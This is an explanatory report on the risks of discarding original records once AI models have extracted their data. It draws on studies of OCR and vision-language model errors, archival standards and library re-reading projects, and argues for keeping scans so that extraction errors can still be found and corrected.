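# Keeping Original Records When AI-Extracted Data Takes Their Place

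## Originals, scans, transcriptions and extracted data

Archives, hospitals, courts and companies hold large stocks of paper, tape and film. For decades they have copied this material, first onto microfilm and later into digital images, for people to read. Software now does much of the reading. An AI model can turn a page image or sound recording into text or database rows with very little typing. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) describes this change among researchers who build datasets from old documents. Until recently they needed text-recognition software and extraction rules, plus a large collection of labelled examples for handwriting. Models that accept images now extract the facts they want from the scan. Once the database exists, the originals can seem redundant, and some organisations discard them. Any database error they could have corrected by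 checking the original then becomes permanent.

In this report, the original, or source, is the paper, tape, file or recording from which somebody made a copy or an extract. A scan is a digital image that copies a page's appearance but not its text. A transcription is the words of a page or recording written out as text. An extract is a selection of facts from the source, stored as database fields such as name, date and dose. Replacement means treating a copy or an extract as the record and discarding what it came from. People actually consult an index, a knowledge base (a store of statements that staff or software query for answers), or an AI model trained on the text, all of which are further from the source than the extract is.

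### A hospital card from 1956

In an invented example, a clerk fills in a hospital admission card by hand in March 1956: Annie Tranter, birth date 3.7.11, Ward 6, phenobarbitone gr. ½ at night. Phenobarbitone is a sedative, and "gr." stands for grain, an old unit of about 65 milligrams. A few days later a nurse pencils "¼ E.B." in the margin beside the dose. Seventy years later, the hospital digitises its cards, and the software reads them without error.

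| Step | What exists of the card |
|---|---|
| Original | The card itself, both sides, ink and pencil, in its place in the box |
| Scan | A picture of whichever sides went through the scanner |
| Transcription | Tranter, Annie. 3.7.11. Ward 6. Phenobarbitone gr. ½ at night ¼ E.B. |
| Extract | Surname: Tranter. Birth date: 1911-07-03. Ward: 6. Drug: phenobarbitone. Dose: ½ grain |
| Index | Tranter, A., 1911, with a record number |
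| Knowledge base | "Patients on Ward 6 received half a grain of phenobarbitone at night." |

The scan is the most faithful of the copies, but it captures only what the operator and the settings allow. A strictly black-and-white image records every dot as either ink or background, so faint pencil can disappear. The back of the card is missing if nobody turns it over. MDDUS's *Risk* (2018), written for members of a British medical defence organisation, describes a real case. A general practice date-stamped incoming letters on the back, and the doctor wrote notes there on what needed doing. A patient moved to a new practice, which scanned only the fronts and shredded the paper. When the patient complained about how the first practice had passed on a laboratory result, the doctor could not remember what had happened, and the handwritten note no longer existed.

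Transcription keeps the ¼ but not its position, so a reader of the text sees two doses and cannot tell that one is a later correction of the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of text-recognition software, say that the output should reconstruct all the visible text, notation and structure, and that a checker should be able to verify every element against the image. A transcription could meet this demanding standard without recording that the ¼ is in pencil and in different handwriting.

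Most of the card's information is lost in the extract. The database's dose field holds only one value, in this case the one written in ink. There is no field for E.B.'s initials, the only clue to who changed the dose. The birth date is entered as 3 July 1911, which assumes that the clerk wrote the day first. That is sensible for a British hospital, but the database doesn't record that an assumption was made.

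*Hybrid Metadata Extraction from League of Nations Index Cards* (Cafiero and Mallard, 2026) describes a project that has done this with real cards. Its first system drew a box around each field before reading it, so every value had a known place on the image. Later, reliable linking mattered more than coordinates, and the project moved to a model that takes in the whole card and returns the fields. The new workflow was simpler and on the whole better, but a checker who doubts a value must now search the card for it.

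Errors in the extract pass into whatever uses it. File numbers on the League's cards serve as keys to digitised files, so one wrong digit breaks the link or leads to somebody else's file. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) notes that transcription errors also pass into retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a model answers questions from passages found by a search. In the invented hospital, the knowledge base has turned one patient's superseded dose into a statement about a ward. A model trained on that statement has no entry for Annie Tranter that anyone could look up and correct.

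### How software reads a page

All of that happened without a single misreading. Real software does misread, and how it does so depends on how it works.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns images of text into text, and its older forms do this by matching shapes. Li and colleagues recount that devices of the 1950s compared each character they sensed with stored templates. Later systems learned the features of letters from examples, but they still matched the marks on the page to the characters they most resembled. When the ink is worn, an "e" can come out as a "c", so that Tranter becomes Trantcr. Most readers would notice that error, but they may miss a 1 misread as a 7 in a date, because the result is still an ordinary date.

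In a vision-language model (VLM), one part converts the image into a sequence of numerical codes, another translates those codes into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model then generates text piece by piece. Each piece depends on the image, the text so far, and what the model learned in training about which words usually follow which.

An example with invented figures shows how this affects a rare surname. Suppose the pen strokes on the card fit "Tranter" three times as well as "Turner", but Turner is twenty times as common a name. Weighing the two together favours Turner by about seven to one (20 divided by 3). A VLM does not do this sum as a separate step, but a name's frequency influences its reading in a similar way. If the frequencies are right, answering "Turner" to strokes like these is correct nearly nine times in ten, which is why context can lower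 the overall error rate. But a Tranter whose card is read this way is entered as "Turner", and nobody using the database has a reason to check the entry. This is a plausible error, meaning wrong output that reads naturally.

Vision-language models (VLMs) often correct misspellings even in perfectly clear text, for example returning "problem" when shown "prbolem". In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems pages printed with deliberate misspellings. When a word's letters were scrambled, most of the VLMs restored the original word at least some of the time, while the two conventional OCR programs never did. One VLM, Gemini-3-Flash, never did either, so the behavior is not inevitable in VLMs.

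Lee and colleagues also looked inside one of the models to see where the rewriting arose. They highlighted a single word on each of 500 pages and asked the model to read it. At several stages of processing, the model gave more weight to the image area of a scrambled word than to that of the same word spelled correctly, so the rewriting was not caused by a failure to detect the scrambling. It occurred when the model's internal representation of the scrambled word stayed close to that of the correct one. Short words were rewritten most often, and words of eight letters or more were never rewritten. Random strings of letters were not rewritten either, presumably because they resemble no real word. The test used clean print, so it does not measure how often rewriting happens with 1950s handwriting.

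A language model can generate text even where a page has nothing legible. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran OCR programs and VLMs on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship. Where they could change the prompt, they instructed the models to mark unreadable text as illegible. On a patch with no recoverable writing, most of the VLMs they compared produced plausible words instead. Different models produced different words, which is good evidence that the words came from the models' knowledge of language and not from the page. Some VLMs also added names to legible lists of names. Gardella and colleagues count linguistically plausible output as a hallucination when the image contradicts it or doesn't directly support it, but they treat reading an "e" as a "c" as an ordinary recognition error.

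The best VLMs in the Uruguayan test still had much lower typical error rates than the OCR programs. The case for VLMs is even stronger with handwriting, which makes up most of a hospital card. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) cites work by Humphries and colleagues in which general language models transcribed eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English handwriting more accurately than specialist models tuned for the task. On printed Greek and Arabic books, *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found that neither family was consistently more accurate. An OCR program trained on similar books did best or tied for best, while one without that training did worse than most of the VLMs. The two families differed in the kind of errors they made, with the VLMs more often substituting real words.

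For this reason, Cafiero and Mallard used a VLM for the descriptive fields on the League of Nations cards but kept a specialised OCR model for file and series numbers, where the VLM was more prone to hallucinate. The dose on Annie Tranter's card is like a file number in that it is short, the surrounding words do little to predict it, and a wrong value looks as plausible as a right one.

### Four kinds of replacement

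Organisations commonly discard the paper and keep the scan, and official bodies accept this. Organisations often destroy originals soon after digitisation, once they have finished their quality checks, according to the NSW Government's *Handling and management of original records*, guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales. In England, family doctors' paper notes are kept in "Lloyd George" envelopes. Primary Care Support England's *Lloyd George envelopes & paper records* confirms that practices may securely destroy an envelope after successful digitisation, and Lincs LMC's *Change to handling of scanned Lloyd George paper records* (2023), a notice to Lincolnshire doctors, adds that this includes the contents. In the United States, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sets the general disposal rules for federal agencies. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about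 GRS 4.5, Digitizing Records* allows agencies to destroy the paper after validation, a check that the copies are good enough to replace it. If the hospital scans and checks its records properly before discarding the paper, a person or better software can still read the pencilled ¼ later.

If the scan is discarded and only the text is kept, a researcher could still search the transcription for initials and build a new field from them, but could no longer check whether the ½ was transcribed correctly. NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* permits agencies to destroy scans that they made only to extract data. This permission does not cover the scanned paper or a scan that has already replaced the paper. Agencies must keep a replacement scan for as long as they would have had to keep the paper.

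When an organisation discards the text and keeps the fields, "½ grain" is all that remains of the dose. American rules allow something close to this for paper forms that serve only for data entry, if all the significant information on the form is in the system. Since August 2026 the Department of Energy's *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023) has set a fixed term of 180 days after verification for such source documents. A tick-box form loses little this way, but the Tranter card would lose its correction unless somebody had judged a pencil mark in the margin to be significant. England's family doctors have had to enter the key points of each patient's notes into an electronic record since 2004, but NHS England's *Digitisation of Lloyd George records* (2023) pairs that summary with a scan of all the notes.

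The last kind is deleting a recording after transcription. NARA permits it for dictation and for meetings that an agency has fully transcribed, but not for interviews or interrogations.

The main worry is text or fields that remain without an image or recording, especially when a generative model produced them. NARA's guidance on paper forms describes information that a person enters manually. A clerk who cannot read a surname can leave the field blank or ask a colleague, but a VLM may enter a wrong name, such as "Turner", and a reviewer would need the card to catch the mistake.

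### Why organisations discard sources

There are serious reasons to discard paper originals. The NHS's *Records storage for operational use* points out that the cost of storing paper grows with the size of the holding and the length of time it is kept. NHS England wants to free rooms in surgeries for clinics, and about six million paper records a year pass through its central handling service. Digital records can be searched, and several people can use one at once. A thief can carry off a box of cards full of names and diagnoses, and there is no automatic log of who has looked at a paper record. Fire or flood can also destroy paper records, and some go missing between practices.

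Organisations also want a single version to work from. Two versions can conflict, and an agency that keeps several formats has to store and maintain them all, and search them all when a lawsuit requires it to hand over documents. NHS England says practice staff rarely refer to the paper notes.

Most of these are reasons for getting rid of paper, and they are much weaker once a scan exists. Scanning both sides of a million cards, at about a megabyte an image, produces about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The disk is not the only expense, because the NHS guidance warns that digital records need constant effort as storage media decay and file formats go out of use. But text and database fields need maintenance too. Scanning weakens the privacy reason least, since a scan of Annie Tranter's card exposes the same medical details as the card, and so does a recording of a consultation.

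Whether an extract can stand in for its source depends partly on who will use it. A hospital that only wants to count its 1956 admissions by ward loses nothing if the cards are discarded. A historian of prescribing needs the pencil mark, and a relative tracing the family needs the surname to be "Tranter", not "Turner". The hospital can check the accuracy of its fields against a sample of the cards while it still has them, but whether it extracted the right fields depends on questions that people may not ask for another thirty years.

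## Recoverability: when an extraction error can still be corrected

An error is recoverable if someone can find and correct it using material that still exists. If the hospital keeps a scan of Annie Tranter's card, a relative who doubts the surname "Turner" can ask to see it, and the hospital can fix the entry. If the hospital keeps only the database, the same error is unrecoverable. Whether an error is recoverable therefore depends on what the organisation has kept, however good its software was.

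An error is detectable if a person or program can find it from the output alone. *A Machine Learning Approach to Quantitative Prosopography* (2018) used OCR text from old newspapers to study groups of people. In one article, the OCR program turned "confident" into "4anrliteii", which is obviously wrong, but few people could correct it without the page. The program also turned "and" into "coil", which is harder to detect because a spell-checker would accept it. Both errors were recoverable because the researchers could look at the page image.

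Information can also be lost without any error, as when the nurse's pencilled ¼ never reached the database. Discarding the card and the scan would make that loss permanent, even though every field is accurate.

### The argument for keeping sources

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every method of extraction makes some errors.
2. Some of those errors leave no trace in the output.
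3. Only the source can settle what the right reading is.
4. So an organisation that discards the source makes those errors permanent.

People make extraction errors too. The national library of the Netherlands paid a contractor to type out 2,000 newspaper pages as a correct text to measure its OCR against, and asked for 99.95% accuracy. According to *Newspaper OCR quality* (2020), from the library's research group KB Lab, scans of poor microfilm made this so difficult that the library lowered the standard to 99.5% for those pages. Today's AI models read far better than the software of that time, and a model may make no errors on a small stack of clean printed forms. The claim that every method makes errors is safe only for collections too large or too worn for anyone to check every value.

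*Profiling of OCR'ed Historical Texts Revisited* (2017) tested how well software can find likely errors in OCR text. In one old book, 73% of the words were right. Correcting every word the software flagged would have raised this to 87%, so the software missed nearly half of the wrong words. In another book, accuracy would have risen from 91% to 96%. Most of the missed errors were short words, or words that the OCR program had split or run together. Among words of more than three characters, accuracy could have reached 96.6% in one book and 98.5% in the other.

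Misreading a long word seldom produces another real word, so most serious misreadings in ordinary prose can be detected. But a dictionary check can't catch a 6 that should be an 8 in a dose, date or file number. Errors are also harder to detect when an AI model replaces an unclear word with a plausible one.

Settling an untraceable error takes either the source or a record that somebody made independently of the extract, so the claim that only the source can do it is too strong. Without the card, the ward's drug book, if it survives, might still show what Annie Tranter received. If the clerk wrote the wrong birth date on the card, only something like the birth register would reveal it. The hospital's index and knowledge base are not independent records, because both came from the extract and repeat its errors. Discarding the source therefore makes permanent only the untraceable errors that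 no independent record covers, but for a ward card from 1956 that could easily be all of them.

### What an extract can retain

An organisation might hope that better software will one day repair its extract without the source. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how far that can go. Let X be what is written on the original, S the scan, and T an extract that software made only from the scan. The mutual information I(X;S) measures, in bits, how much seeing the scan reduces a person's uncertainty about the original. It equals H(X) − H(X|S), where H(X) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(X|S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The inequality is:

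I(X;T) ≤ I(X;S)

To prove it, write out in two ways the information that the scan and the extract together give about the original:

I(X;S) + I(X;T|S) = I(X;T) + I(X;S|T)

Someone who already has the scan (S) learns nothing more about the original (X) from the extract (T), so I(X;T|S) = 0 and therefore I(X;S) = I(X;T) + I(X;S|T). Mutual information is never negative, so the scan holds at least as much information about the original as the extract does. The term I(X;S|T) is the information the scan would add for someone who has the extract, which is exactly what an organisation loses when it deletes the scan.

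Suppose a digit on a card is equally likely to be a 6 or an 8, which is one bit of uncertainty. If an extractor misreads either digit as the other 10% of the time, its output leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty (−(0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9)) and so provides 0.53 bits about the digit. A careful reader who misreads the scan 1% of the time is left with 0.08 bits of uncertainty and so gets 0.92 bits from the scan, which must contain at least that much. If the hospital keeps only the extract, every 6 in the database has a one in ten chance of being an 8, and no later program can improve on those odds from the extract alone.

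A better-designed extract would retain more. Suppose the extractor reads 80% of the digits perfectly and guesses the other 20%, getting half its guesses right. It is still wrong 10% of the time. But if it marks each guess, the extract holds 0.80 bits per digit on average, because a user knows which digits to trust. Schneider, Maurer and Marschall (2023), in *Nautilus*, describe software at Luxembourg's national library that similarly stores confidence scores with its text. The marks show a checker where to look, but correcting a marked digit still requires a scan.

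The inequality applies only if the extract came from the scan alone. Software that also consulted the ward's drug book could produce an extract with more information about the dose than the scan has. A vision-language model's knowledge that Turner is a more common surname than Tranter doesn't have this effect, because it is about names in general, not what the clerk wrote on this card. Some errors in a text can still be corrected despite the inequality. "Trantcr" has six of the seven letters in "Tranter", which is usually enough to identify the name.

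A checksum does not help find or correct extraction errors. It is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Checking it compares the file with an earlier state of the same file, not with the original card. If the card says "Tranter" but the database says "Turner", the checksum will still match as long as the file is unchanged. Correcting the name breaks the match, just as corruption from a failing disk would. When the Luxembourg library improved its newspaper text, its software had to put new checksums into the records that accompany the files.

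### Reversible and non-reversible transformations

Archivists take their standard vocabulary for this problem from the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) reference model, which is also the international standard ISO 14721. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body for space agencies, wrote the model for any organisation that must preserve information for a long time.

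CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012) uses the word "transformation" for a preservation step that alters the content of an archive's holdings. A transformation is reversible if the new representation maps one-to-one back to the original, so that the old form can be rebuilt from the new one. The standard's example of a transformation is converting text from ASCII, an old character code, to Unicode, the modern one, which is reversible because each ASCII character has its own Unicode equivalent. A transformation is non-reversible if nobody can guarantee that it is reversible, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to discard the old form. CCSDS kept both definitions word for word in a 2020 draft of the edition that ISO published in 2025.

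You can recover a scan exactly from a losslessly compressed copy but not from a transcription, even a perfect one, because many different images would yield the words "Phenobarbitone gr. ½ at night". Converting the transcription to database fields removes still more information.

The model allows non-reversible transformations. It describes properties that an archive can check afterwards, and under the model, keeping these properties intact is necessary but not sufficient to show that the information was adequately preserved. For the hospital, one such property might be that every card has a record. A missing record would prove there was an error, but the doses could still be wrong even if every card had a record.

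The standard also distinguishes between a "version" of a stored package, which is a candidate to replace the package it came from, and a "derived" package, which an archive makes by extracting or aggregating information from other packages. The definition of a derived package does not mention replacement. Database fields taken from scanned cards fit that definition, so a hospital that keeps the fields and deletes the scans is treating a derived package as a version.

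### The value of reading a source again

Suppose the hospital extracts ten fields from each of a million cards. At an error rate of 0.5%, 50,000 of the ten million fields are wrong. Some years later, a better model could reread the scans with an error rate of 0.1%, which would leave 10,000 wrong fields. If the hospital has deleted the scans, it still has 50,000 wrong fields and doesn't know which they are.

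The hospital can do better still by comparing the two readings. If the models make errors independently, they will disagree on roughly 60,000 fields and both be wrong on only about 50. A clerk who takes half a minute to settle each disagreement by checking the scan would need about 500 hours, compared with more than 80,000 to check every field. Real models' errors are not independent, because a smudged figure is hard for both to read, so more than 50 shared errors would remain.

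Keeping scans has what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. An organisation with scans can re-read them when a better model appears or reading gets cheaper, or not at all. It can also delete them later, but it cannot undo a deletion. This option is worth most while reading software is improving fast, as it now is for handwriting, and least for documents such as tick-box forms, which software already reads almost perfectly.

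Keeping the source also lets people answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the first extraction. The historian of prescribing could go back to the scans for marginal notes and initials. Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's online newspaper collection, lets people search and view old pages. *American Stories* (2023) ran its own OCR software on about 20 million of the Library's scans to build a large structured dataset of American newspaper text. The software's character error rate was under 5% even on the harder of two test samples, which was balanced across the decades from 1856 to 1926. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), the current edition of the OAIS standard, notes that organisations may want information that they can reprocess and use in new ways.

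### Libraries that re-read their scans

The National Library of Finland estimated that 25–30% of the 2.4 billion words in its digitised newspapers and journals were wrong. In *Ground Truth OCR Sample Data of Finnish Historical Newspapers and Journals*, Kettunen, Koistinen and Kervinen (2020) tested whether running OCR on the scans again would reduce the errors. The library and a contractor first corrected the text of 479 pages by hand, which gave about 472,000 reference words. The old OCR text matched 73.1% of these words. The new text, from a free program that the library had trained on the old typefaces in its collection, matched 85.4%.

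| | Right after re-reading | Wrong after re-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 312,192 words | 32,953 words |
| Wrong before | 90,877 words | 35,881 words |

Re-reading fixed nearly three wrong words for every right word it made wrong. The number of wrong characters fell by about a quarter, but the words that remained wrong averaged 3.2 wrong characters each, up from 2.3.

Kettunen and colleagues also tried to correct the old text without the scans, using a program that looks for similar words. This comes close to a direct test of whether an organisation needs its images. The program fixed 47% of the wrong words but spoiled more right words than it fixed. Re-reading the scans fixed 72%. The program's score suffered because it could not handle capital letters, and it had done much less damage in earlier trials on smaller samples, but it did worse than re-reading even on the most generous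 scoring. Programs of this kind can usually correct only words with one or two wrong letters, perhaps three. Re-reading corrected a word with more errors than that, turning "fofoufsessct" into "kokouksessa", Finnish for "in the meeting".

The Luxembourg library re-read its newspapers on a larger scale. Its software predicted which blocks of text were already good enough and re-read only the rest, about 23% of the lines. One machine processed 475,000 pages in about 15 days. On test pages with hand-typed text, the character accuracy of the re-read blocks rose by nearly ten percentage points on average. The library had no hand-typed text for most of the collection, so its main result, that 28 million more lines now meet its quality standard, is an estimate from its prediction software. An earlier pilot with a different program had produced slightly worse text than the existing text, but the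 library could try again a few years later because it still had the scans.

The Library of Congress is redoing the text recognition on the oldest scans in Chronicling America. Yarasavage (2025), in *Improving Machine-Readable Text for Newspapers in Chronicling America*, reported that it had reprocessed 170,000 of more than 23 million pages. He shows a paragraph that was mostly unrecognisable before and readable afterwards, but gives no error rates. He warns that many of the images came from poor microfilm, or from newsprint that had decayed before it was filmed. The data-processing inequality applies here too, since no program can recover from a scan of microfilm what the film did not capture.

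Re-reading old scans is not always worth the cost. When the Dutch library ran 2,000 test pages through a newer version of its OCR program, the improvement was small, and the results for one newspaper got worse. The library's systems could not manage several versions of the same text, and changing them would have been disruptive. KB Lab concluded that re-reading the older scans was not cost-effective and that the money was better spent on digitising more material. That judgement was based on the software and budget of 2020, and because the library still had its scans, it could reconsider when either changed.

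### The Lunar Orbiter tapes

In 1966 and 1967, five NASA spacecraft called Lunar Orbiters photographed the Moon ahead of the Apollo landings. They developed their film on board, and it never came back to Earth. Wingo and Byrne explain in *Analysis of Lunar Orbiter Images Recovered From Analog Tape* that each spacecraft scanned its film with a fine beam of light and radioed the result home. Ground equipment recorded the signal on magnetic tape and displayed it at the same time on a picture tube. A camera photographed the screen, and technicians assembled the resulting strips of film, photographed them again and made prints for analysis.

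The film copies lost the lightest and darkest tones. Wingo and Byrne think the coating of the picture tube was responsible. No later scan of the film copies could have recovered those tones, but the tapes still had them.

The National Archives had custody of the tapes until 1987, according to its *Shooting the Moon* (2018). Nancy Evans, a co-founder of NASA's archive of planetary data, then helped get them moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Her team also acquired the last surviving drives that could play them, but NASA would not pay for the recovery. When Evans retired, she obtained the drives as salvage and stored them in a horse barn on her property. In 2007 Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing took over the tapes and began restoring the images, later with money from NASA. By 2014 the project had recovered about 2,000 pictures from 1,500 tapes, according to MPR News' *Historic lunar photos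 rescued, restored* (2014).

MPR News also said that the images now had a higher resolution than had ever been possible, but Wingo and Byrne say that the resolution is largely unaffected. The dynamic range, the span from the darkest tone to the brightest, did improve. In one section of an image that they checked closely, the greys almost exactly matched those of the spacecraft's film. They were assessing their own project while looking for more funding, but they measured the match against a grey scale already on the film, which is a fairly objective test.

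A source that nobody has the equipment to read is no more useful for correcting errors than a discarded one. The Lunar Orbiter images nearly became unreadable, because the tapes were useless without the drives to read them.

### Other records, harmless errors and storage costs

Other records often reveal errors, which is an argument against keeping everything, but they help only if they survive and someone has a reason to look. A wrong file number on a League of Nations card leads to the wrong file, and a user who opens it may notice. The hospital's drug books take up shelf space, as its cards do, and may have been discarded for the same reason. When two records disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

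Many errors do no harm. The Finnish library's users had made few complaints, although more than a quarter of the words may have been wrong. A newspaper article usually repeats its important words, so a search can find it even if the OCR program got several of them wrong. But people can't complain about articles their searches missed. *Optical character recognition quality affects perceived usefulness of historical newspaper clippings* (2022) cites an experiment with Portuguese texts in which search results became measurably worse once 5% of the words were wrong.

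How much an error matters depends on where it occurs. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) argue in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* that average error rates give scholars limited insight into how reliable a text is. Counting lost bits doesn't measure importance either, since a bit lost from a dose counts the same as one lost from a ward number. Suppose only one in a hundred of the hospital's 50,000 wrong fields would ever affect anybody. Nobody knows which 500 fields those are, so the hospital would have to keep the scans of all million cards to be able to correct them.

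Scans are cheap to store, even the 10 terabytes of page images that the Luxembourg library re-read, but the Lunar Orbiter tapes needed a warehouse and machines that nobody made any more. NASA's refusal to pay for recovering the tapes is easier to understand because it already had usable film. The Dutch library objected to the cost of re-reading, but an organisation pays that only if it decides a new reading is worth having, whereas it pays for storage every year, whether or not anyone goes back to the scans.

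## Fidelity: what machine readers get wrong

How much an organisation loses by discarding its scans depends on what the software misread. A reading is faithful if it reproduces what the source says, mistakes included. If the clerk who filled in Annie Tranter's card had written "phenobarbitome", a faithful transcription would keep the misspelling. Scholars who edit old documents call this diplomatic transcription. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made it the standard for a collection of nearly 100,000 historical pages, so that a system reading them only has to transcribe what is there.

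A reading can be faithful to a record and still be untrue, because the record itself may be wrong. Germany's patent office sometimes printed the same number beside two different patents. Griesshaber and Streb, who describe in *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* how they turned the office's registers into a database, kept these duplicates because correcting them would have introduced numbers that the registers never contained. An unfaithful reading, such as "Turner", can look natural.

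Fidelity means that something on the page supports each value in the database. Suppose an ink blot hides the ward number on one card, and a model trained on the hospital's other cards enters 6 because most of them list ward 6. The entry is probably right, but the model guessed it from the other cards instead of reading it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) does not count such a value as a successful transcription. It recommends that software mark fields without visible support as absent, illegible or inferred, and link every other value to the part of the image it came from.

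### Character and word error rates

The usual score for a transcription is the character error rate (CER). Let S, D and I be the numbers of characters that an editor would have to substitute, delete and insert to turn the output into the true text, and let N be the length of the true text. Then:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with whole words.

Suppose a page has 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, and a program reads the surname García as Garcés. Two characters are wrong, so the CER is 2/2,000, or 0.1%, and the WER is 1/330, or 0.3%. Most archives would be very happy with those scores, but the page now names the wrong person. Another program reads García correctly but misreads 40 letters elsewhere, producing words such as "thc" and "govcrnment". Its CER is 2%, twenty times higher, yet a reader can follow the text and a search for García still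 finds the page. Gardella and colleagues cite earlier research on search and information extraction, which also found that errors in names and other key terms often do a lot of damage while barely changing the CER.

Both scores also depend on a reference text that someone typed, and typists make mistakes. Semnani and colleagues looked closely at 50 pages from their collection and found that the reference text for two of them left out part of the page.

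### Uruguay's dictatorship archive

The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most are typewritten reports by government agencies, and researchers use them to identify victims and to reconstruct what the state did. The country's human rights institution released 175 of the pages for research after a manual review to exclude sensitive personal information. In July 2026, Gardella and colleagues published a comparison of 18 system configurations on these pages. Four were conventional OCR programs. The other 14 were VLMs, with one model, Qwen 3.6, tested both with and without a mode in which it generates reasoning before its answer. Five of the 18 show the pattern:

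| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 without reasoning | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR | VLM built for documents | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| DocTR | OCR program | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| Tesseract | OCR program | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

Qwen 3.6 had the best median character error rate (CER), 1.72%, which means it got at most one character in 58 wrong on half of the pages. Its mean was 11.17%, so its error rate on the worse half of the archive sample averaged more than 20%, and it failed badly on some of those pages. By mean CER, the OCR program DocTR beat nine of the 14 VLM configurations, including the one with the best median. By median word error rate, every VLM configuration beat every OCR program. The table can therefore support choosing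 either kind of software, depending on the measure used.

Gardella and colleagues then examined the errors and described four types. Some transcriptions were incomplete. A VLM would skip the start, middle or end of a page, or get stuck in a loop and generate the same fragment repeatedly, often after a long row of dots. A loop can push a page's CER above 100%, because a model can insert any number of characters. Anyone who opens the file will notice a loop, but a missing paragraph in the middle of a report is hard to notice without the original page.

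The VLMs also corrected spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" as the typist had it. Correcting "avejas" requires a choice, since it is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep). DocTR kept the misspellings but made recognition errors. Surya-OCR corrected less than the other VLMs, but where the image was ambiguous it often produced an English word in a Spanish document.

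Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the tendency to repair text towards real words by scrambling characters in Greek and Arabic text, rendering the result as clean images and asking each system to read it. The median rise in character error rate was between 11 and 42 percentage points for the vision-language models (VLMs) and between 3 and 6 points for the OCR programs. Changing only the order of the words had almost no effect on either group. Part of the gap may come from VLMs being worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences, rather than from repair. Either explanation would mean much the same problem for an archive full of rare surnames and abbreviations.

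Spurious additions were text that matched nothing on the page. For example, VLMs generated plausible words for unreadable patches even when the prompt told them to mark the text as illegible. They also added names to lists even where the typing was clear, which is harder to excuse and creates false evidence in an archive that people search for victims.

In the last group of errors, a VLM replaced a word with another of the same kind. It swapped one person's name for another's, or one country for another, in sentences that otherwise matched the page. Most of these passages were clearly legible, so a better scan would not have helped. Each error amounts to only a few character edits, like the difference between García and Garcés.

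The study has two large gaps. Because the archive is sensitive, Gardella and colleagues tested only open systems that they could run on their own machines, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models. They also did not count how often each of the four types of failure occurred. Their examples show that VLMs add names to lists, but not whether this happens on one page in ten or one in a thousand. An archive would need to know that rate before relying on the text alone.

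### Handwriting and forms

Semnani and colleagues tested commercial models on harder material. They trained a small VLM, also called CHURRO, on their historical collection and compared it with the leading models of 2025 on 1,170 test pages in 29 language groups. They measured similarity, which is 100% minus the edits needed to turn a model's output into the correct text, as a share of the longer of the two, so higher is better.

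On handwriting, CHURRO averaged 70.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.6% and Microsoft's Azure OCR service 47.7%. On print, they averaged 82.3%, 80.9% and 71.9%. The handwriting averages include Khmer and Sanskrit, which no system read well. On English handwriting, CHURRO reached 84.0%.

Semnani and colleagues read a sample of 50 outputs themselves. Before the extra training, the same small model had produced major hallucinations in 36% of them. Given an eighteenth-century Dutch letter that it could not transcribe, it generated "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). After training, they found no hallucinations in the sample. Zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but it is good evidence that training on the right kind of page can sharply reduce how often VLMs invent text.

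*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with forms. Bangladesh's land registers are handwritten, and one wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record. The team trained a small open model on about 130,000 pages that staff had already typed up, then tested it on villages outside the training data. Their score is an average over the fields of a record, and a number gets full credit only if every digit is right.

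The trained model scored 95.0% on index pages and 96.8% on full records. Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model tested, scored 78.7% and 81.2%, even with two solved pages as examples and a sharper image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without examples, scored 72.6% on the index pages.

Claude Opus 5.5, a current commercial model, got the record number wrong on 49 of the 200 sampled index pages, misreading a single digit in 37 of them. Nearly all of its wrong numbers would have looked ordinary in a database. The trained model got 12 wrong, 11 of them by one digit. Several Bengali digits are easy to confuse, and the registers come from one district, so these error rates can't be assumed to hold for English hospital cards. *MedDocBench*, a benchmark for reading clinical forms, lists the difficulties of those forms as noisy handwriting, specialist abbreviations, ambiguous tick marks and a shortage of labelled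 examples.

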